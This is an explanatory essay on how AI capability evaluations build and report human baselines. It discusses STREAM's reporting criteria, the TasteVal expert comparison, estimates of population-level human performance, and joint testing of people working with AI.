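At the design stage, researchers should choose the sample size with a power calculation, because a small sample gives a noisy baseline. They should also recruit participants to limit selection bias. Fifteen experts from one research group, for example, have probably learned the same methods and may make the same mistakes. Researchers should state exactly what expertise participants need, because "expert" alone is too vague.

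Developers design capability tests mainly for models, so people may need a different format. People will do better with a survey page and a text box than with the long block of plain text and rigid answer-formatting rules that a model can cope with. Both still take the same test as long as only the presentation changes.

People taking the test need enough time, suitable tools and a good reason to try. McCaslin and colleagues compare this to elicitation, the work developers do to get the best performance out of a model, for example by trying different prompts. A developer who spends weeks on elicitation but gives unpaid volunteers twenty minutes hasn't made a fair comparison. The right amount of time depends on the purpose of the evaluation. For dangerous capabilities, it often makes sense to give participants the same conditions as people who might misuse the model.

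Finally, researchers should report human and model scores with the same statistics and give the uncertainty for both. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a gap is real. If the two tests still differ in some important way, researchers should disclose that.

### What earns credit under STREAM

Five of STREAM's 28 criteria concern baselines. Three apply if the developer has a human baseline and two if it doesn't. Each criterion is worth one point, and meeting only the minimum earns half a point.

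| Criterion | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Baseliners | Their number and qualifications, including the exact field of any experts | The method of recruitment and any likely source of bias in it |
| Human scores | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, a reason for the choice of statistics, and any important differences between the human and AI tests |
| Test conditions | The time allowed and the resources available | How researchers motivated people, and the time people actually spent on a typical question |
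| Reason for having no human baseline | A brief justification | Supporting details, such as a rough estimate of the cost |
| Substitute for a human baseline | Another way to interpret the model's score | Why the substitute is useful, and its main uncertainties |

The information has to be in the model report itself, so a developer that uses a published benchmark but leaves out the original paper's human scores gets no credit for them. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to find the evidence in one place, and they note that a few sentences are enough to meet many of the criteria.

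They also provide invented examples of ideal reporting. The one for human baselines describes 15 experts with doctorates in relevant fields, 13 of them based in the US. The experts have eight hours, a limit based on a trial run with three other people, and can use the internet but not AI assistants. They earn $200 an hour plus bonuses for high scores, and 14 of the 15 rate their own effort at 8 out of 10 or higher. Their average score is 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%.

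The reporting is excellent, but the interval is about 20 points wide. If that width comes from variation among the experts, their scores have a standard deviation of about 18.6 points, and reliably detecting a 10-point gap would take about 27 people.

McCaslin and colleagues state that STREAM grades reporting, not the quality of the evaluation. A developer could test four colleagues for ten minutes without pay, disclose all of this and get full marks. The disclosure would still be useful, because readers would know not to rely on the result. But a high STREAM score is not evidence that a baseline is sound, and a company shouldn't cite it as such.

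### The best of two or three experts

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) followed much of the advice on running a baseline. The benchmark tests how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. On each of eight tasks, the test-taker describes experiments to a separate AI agent, which writes the code, runs it and reports back. The test-taker has 40 hours of computing time on one high-end chip, and 120 hours overall.

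The baseliners were 24 researchers with experience related to their tasks. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand. The researchers worked with the same coding agent and budgets as the models, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

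The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the computing time the experts need to reach a given score divided by the computing time the model needs. If the best expert takes 40 hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

Comparing the best human attempt with a model's average over several runs sets a high bar for the model. But the best of two or three people falls short of the best that experts can do. A fourth person from the same pool would have a one in four chance of beating the first three, because each of the four is equally likely to be the best. TasteVal has three experts per task on average, so one more attempt at each task would raise the baseline on about two of the eight tasks.

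Jaffe and Sherburn calculate the confidence interval by resampling the tasks and the model's runs while holding the human results fixed, so it doesn't account for the large variance they found among the humans. An interval that allowed for different experts would be wider. The current one starts at 1.15, so the wider one might include 1, the point at which the model and the experts are equal.

The experts also seem to have needed time to get used to the format. An AI monitor rejected an average of 5.6 of their proposed experiments per attempt, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, usually because the description left out something the coding agent needed. The rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten hours of computing time than in the first ten. Rejected proposals used no computing time, so Jaffe and Sherburn don't see them as clear evidence that the baseline is too low. A practice task would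 probably still have helped.

The baseline supports the fairly narrow claim that Opus 5.5 probably makes better use of computing time than the best of two or three unaided experts on small experiments with quick, clear feedback. It does not test the ability to choose which problems to work on, which is also part of what researchers mean by taste.

### When a human baseline is too costly or no longer useful

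The average expert attempt at a TasteVal task cost $9,123, mostly salary, while an Opus 5.5 run cost $282. The 24 expert attempts cost about $219,000 in total. Hiring twenty experts per task, roughly the number needed to detect the 10-point gap in the first section's example, would have cost about $1.5 million. A leading AI company could afford that, but most university groups could not, so strictly requiring a large expert baseline for every evaluation would leave much of the testing to the companies.

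Legal restrictions can also make it hard to run a human baseline. In another of STREAM's invented examples, a test covers knowledge that falls under US export controls. Every participant would have to count as a "US person" under the rules, and approval for each technical area would take six to twelve months. McCaslin and colleagues accept reasons like these for having no human baseline if the developer explains them and offers another reference point.

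One option is to ask experts what score would be worrying. In STREAM's example, eight biosecurity experts agree over three rounds that a score of 45% to 65% would be moderately concerning and a score above 65% highly concerning. This is a reasonable way to inform a decision, but it doesn't show how well the experts themselves would score.

A developer whose model is well behind the frontier can instead show that it scores below a more capable model. This works less well at the frontier. If each model is only slightly better than the last, every comparison can look reassuring even as capabilities become dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues call this a "ratcheting" effect. Google DeepMind took this risk when it compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models.

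Human baselines also become less useful as models improve. STREAM allows developers to omit the baseline if weaker models have already scored well above experts. That seems right, because a more precise human score would then change very little, but it requires someone to have measured the experts properly.

TasteVal is already partly in this position. Once a model passes the experts' best score, its multiplier depends on how quickly it reached that score, not on how far it exceeded it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with an earlier one, Claude Opus 5.0, and convert the results into human terms using models that overlap with both the experts and Opus 5.0. So the 2.30 multiplier for Opus 5.5 compares it with people only indirectly. A simpler measure directly compares how much each final score improves on a deliberately weak solution. By that measure, Opus 5.5 achieved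 1.14 times the experts' improvement, with an interval from 1.01 to 1.31.

### Baselines for people in general

Expert baselines don't show how AI compares with most people. To measure this, Burnell and colleagues propose placing each AI system on the distribution of scores from a representative sample of adults, separately for ten abilities such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. They exclude adults without an upper secondary education because they want to know how systems will handle real-world situations, which often require knowledge and skills that people develop at school.

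A system above the median on all ten abilities would match at least half the sample on each. Burnell and colleagues also describe a system at the 99th percentile on all ten, which could match almost anyone in the sample. They add that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture everything people can do.

Showing that a system performs at the 99th percentile of adults would take a random sample of about 300 people, none of whom beat it. If the system beats everyone in a random sample of 100, it is still plausible (at 95% confidence) that 3% of the population would beat it. Even with the larger sample, the comparison would be with adults in general, most of whom would be guessing on a virology test.

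Romero and colleagues try to compare AI with the whole world population without testing anyone new. They use existing results, including those from international school tests and a public reasoning test called ICAR. For each question, they give a language model the text, the correct answer, a description of the people who took the test and the share who got it right. They then ask the model to estimate what share of the world's population would get it right, allowing for differences in factors such as age, schooling and health. In one example, 19% of the 15-year-olds who took an international school test correctly answered a question about walking speed.

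They convert the estimates into difficulty levels:

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the estimated share of people who would succeed, and B is a base fitted separately for each ability. With a base of 10, one person in 10 could answer a level 1 question and one in 100 could answer a level 2 question. An AI system's level would then indicate how rare its ability is among people.

Nobody has given these tests to a random sample of humanity, so the estimates can't be checked directly. Romero and colleagues instead check whether language models can predict the results of everyone who took a test from the results of one subgroup, such as women or people from one country. On ICAR, the models' predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points for assuming that everyone scored the same as the subgroup.

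They helped much less on TIMSS, a set of maths and science tests for schoolchildren in dozens of countries. The models' estimates were off by 12 to 16 points, compared with 13 for the simple assumption, and correlated less strongly with the true results (0.53 to 0.71, against 0.83). The correlation was about 0.59 for a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia, but 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, Egypt and Indonesia, which is a serious problem for a method meant to represent the world.

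The estimates also depend heavily on which language model makes them. For the ICAR questions, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates of how humanity would do differed from the original participants' results by 17 points on average, and Grok 3's differed by 34. The two models' estimates must therefore differ from each other by at least roughly 17 points on average.

Romero and colleagues deny that their method is circular. They compare it to choosing the average human foot as a unit of length, which people can then use to measure feet and anything else. That is a fair defence of the choice of unit, but a language model is still estimating the human performance on which the unit is based. The scale may be good enough for rough claims about which questions few people could answer, but it can't replace a measured baseline when the gap between people and AI is small. Romero and colleagues also acknowledge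 that the world population includes babies and people with cognitive decline, which may make "human level" easier for AI to reach.

### People and AI together

TasteVal's experts worked mostly unaided, but participants in *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) could use Claude Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The benchmark tests whether a model can build an AI agent for a business, such as one that checks invoices, after interviewing a simulated customer about what the agent should do. Two people who had not written the task attempted each of the seven tasks, with a soft limit of four hours. Srivastava and colleagues compare the participants' scores with the average of three successful attempts by Opus 4.8 alone.

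On a scale from 0 to 1, the people averaged 0.58 across the tasks and the model averaged 0.54. Counting only the better human attempt at each task, as TasteVal does, would raise the human score to 0.66. The model beat the human average on three tasks but beat the better attempt on only one. These figures are imprecise because each task had only two human attempts. For example, on the task of turning customer calls into structured records, one person scored 0.45 and the other 0.74.

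Since all the participants could use Opus 4.8, the scores can't show whether Opus 4.8 builds agents better than unaided people do. They are better evidence of what a person adds to the model. People may help by asking better questions, since participants uncovered 83% of the customer's requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8 alone. But some of the difference in scores could come from the software, because the participants had Claude Code and the model alone ran in a system the researchers had built.

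Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the field should test people and AI together much more. They think benchmarks steer development, and that rewarding AI for beating people encourages companies to build replacements for workers. Such benchmarks also neglect skills that make AI a good partner, such as asking questions and expressing uncertainty. The paper cites a study by Bansal and colleagues in which improving an AI's solo accuracy could make the team perform worse, because people found the AI's behaviour harder to predict. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) make an economic case for a similar change and suggest randomised trials to measure what improves a team's output.

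A joint test, like an uplift study, shows how much AI helps people. A hospital would want to know this before giving its doctors a system like MAI-DxO, and so would a government worried about novices using AI to make weapons. A joint test is less informative about AI that works without people. McCaslin and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI both regarded a system that could automate a junior AI researcher's work as high risk. A joint test of researchers using such a system would not show whether it could do the work without them. Kulveit and colleagues don't want to abandon standalone tests, and they accept that some systems, such as self-driving cars, need them.

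Tests of people working with AI also need baselines for the people alone and the AI alone. Suppose people score 60 alone and 75 with AI. The AI has added 15 points, but whether the people have added anything depends on how the AI scores alone. If it scores 70, the people have improved its results by 5 points. If it scores 80, they have lowered its results by 5 points, and using the AI alone may work best.

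Joint testing faces the cost objection too. Kulveit and colleagues concede that recruiting people and getting ethics approval is slower and more expensive than running a model on a fixed set of questions. They would use cheap standalone tests for basic screening and reserve real participants mainly for systems close to deployment. Between those stages, they suggest that AI models could stand in for people, but warn that current models probably underrepresent fatigue, bias and the variety of real users. Shared recruitment platforms would lower the cost of both joint trials and human baseline studies. A joint trial that includes a group working without AI could also provide a human baseline if the researchers ran the model alone on the same tasks, which is usually the cheapest part.
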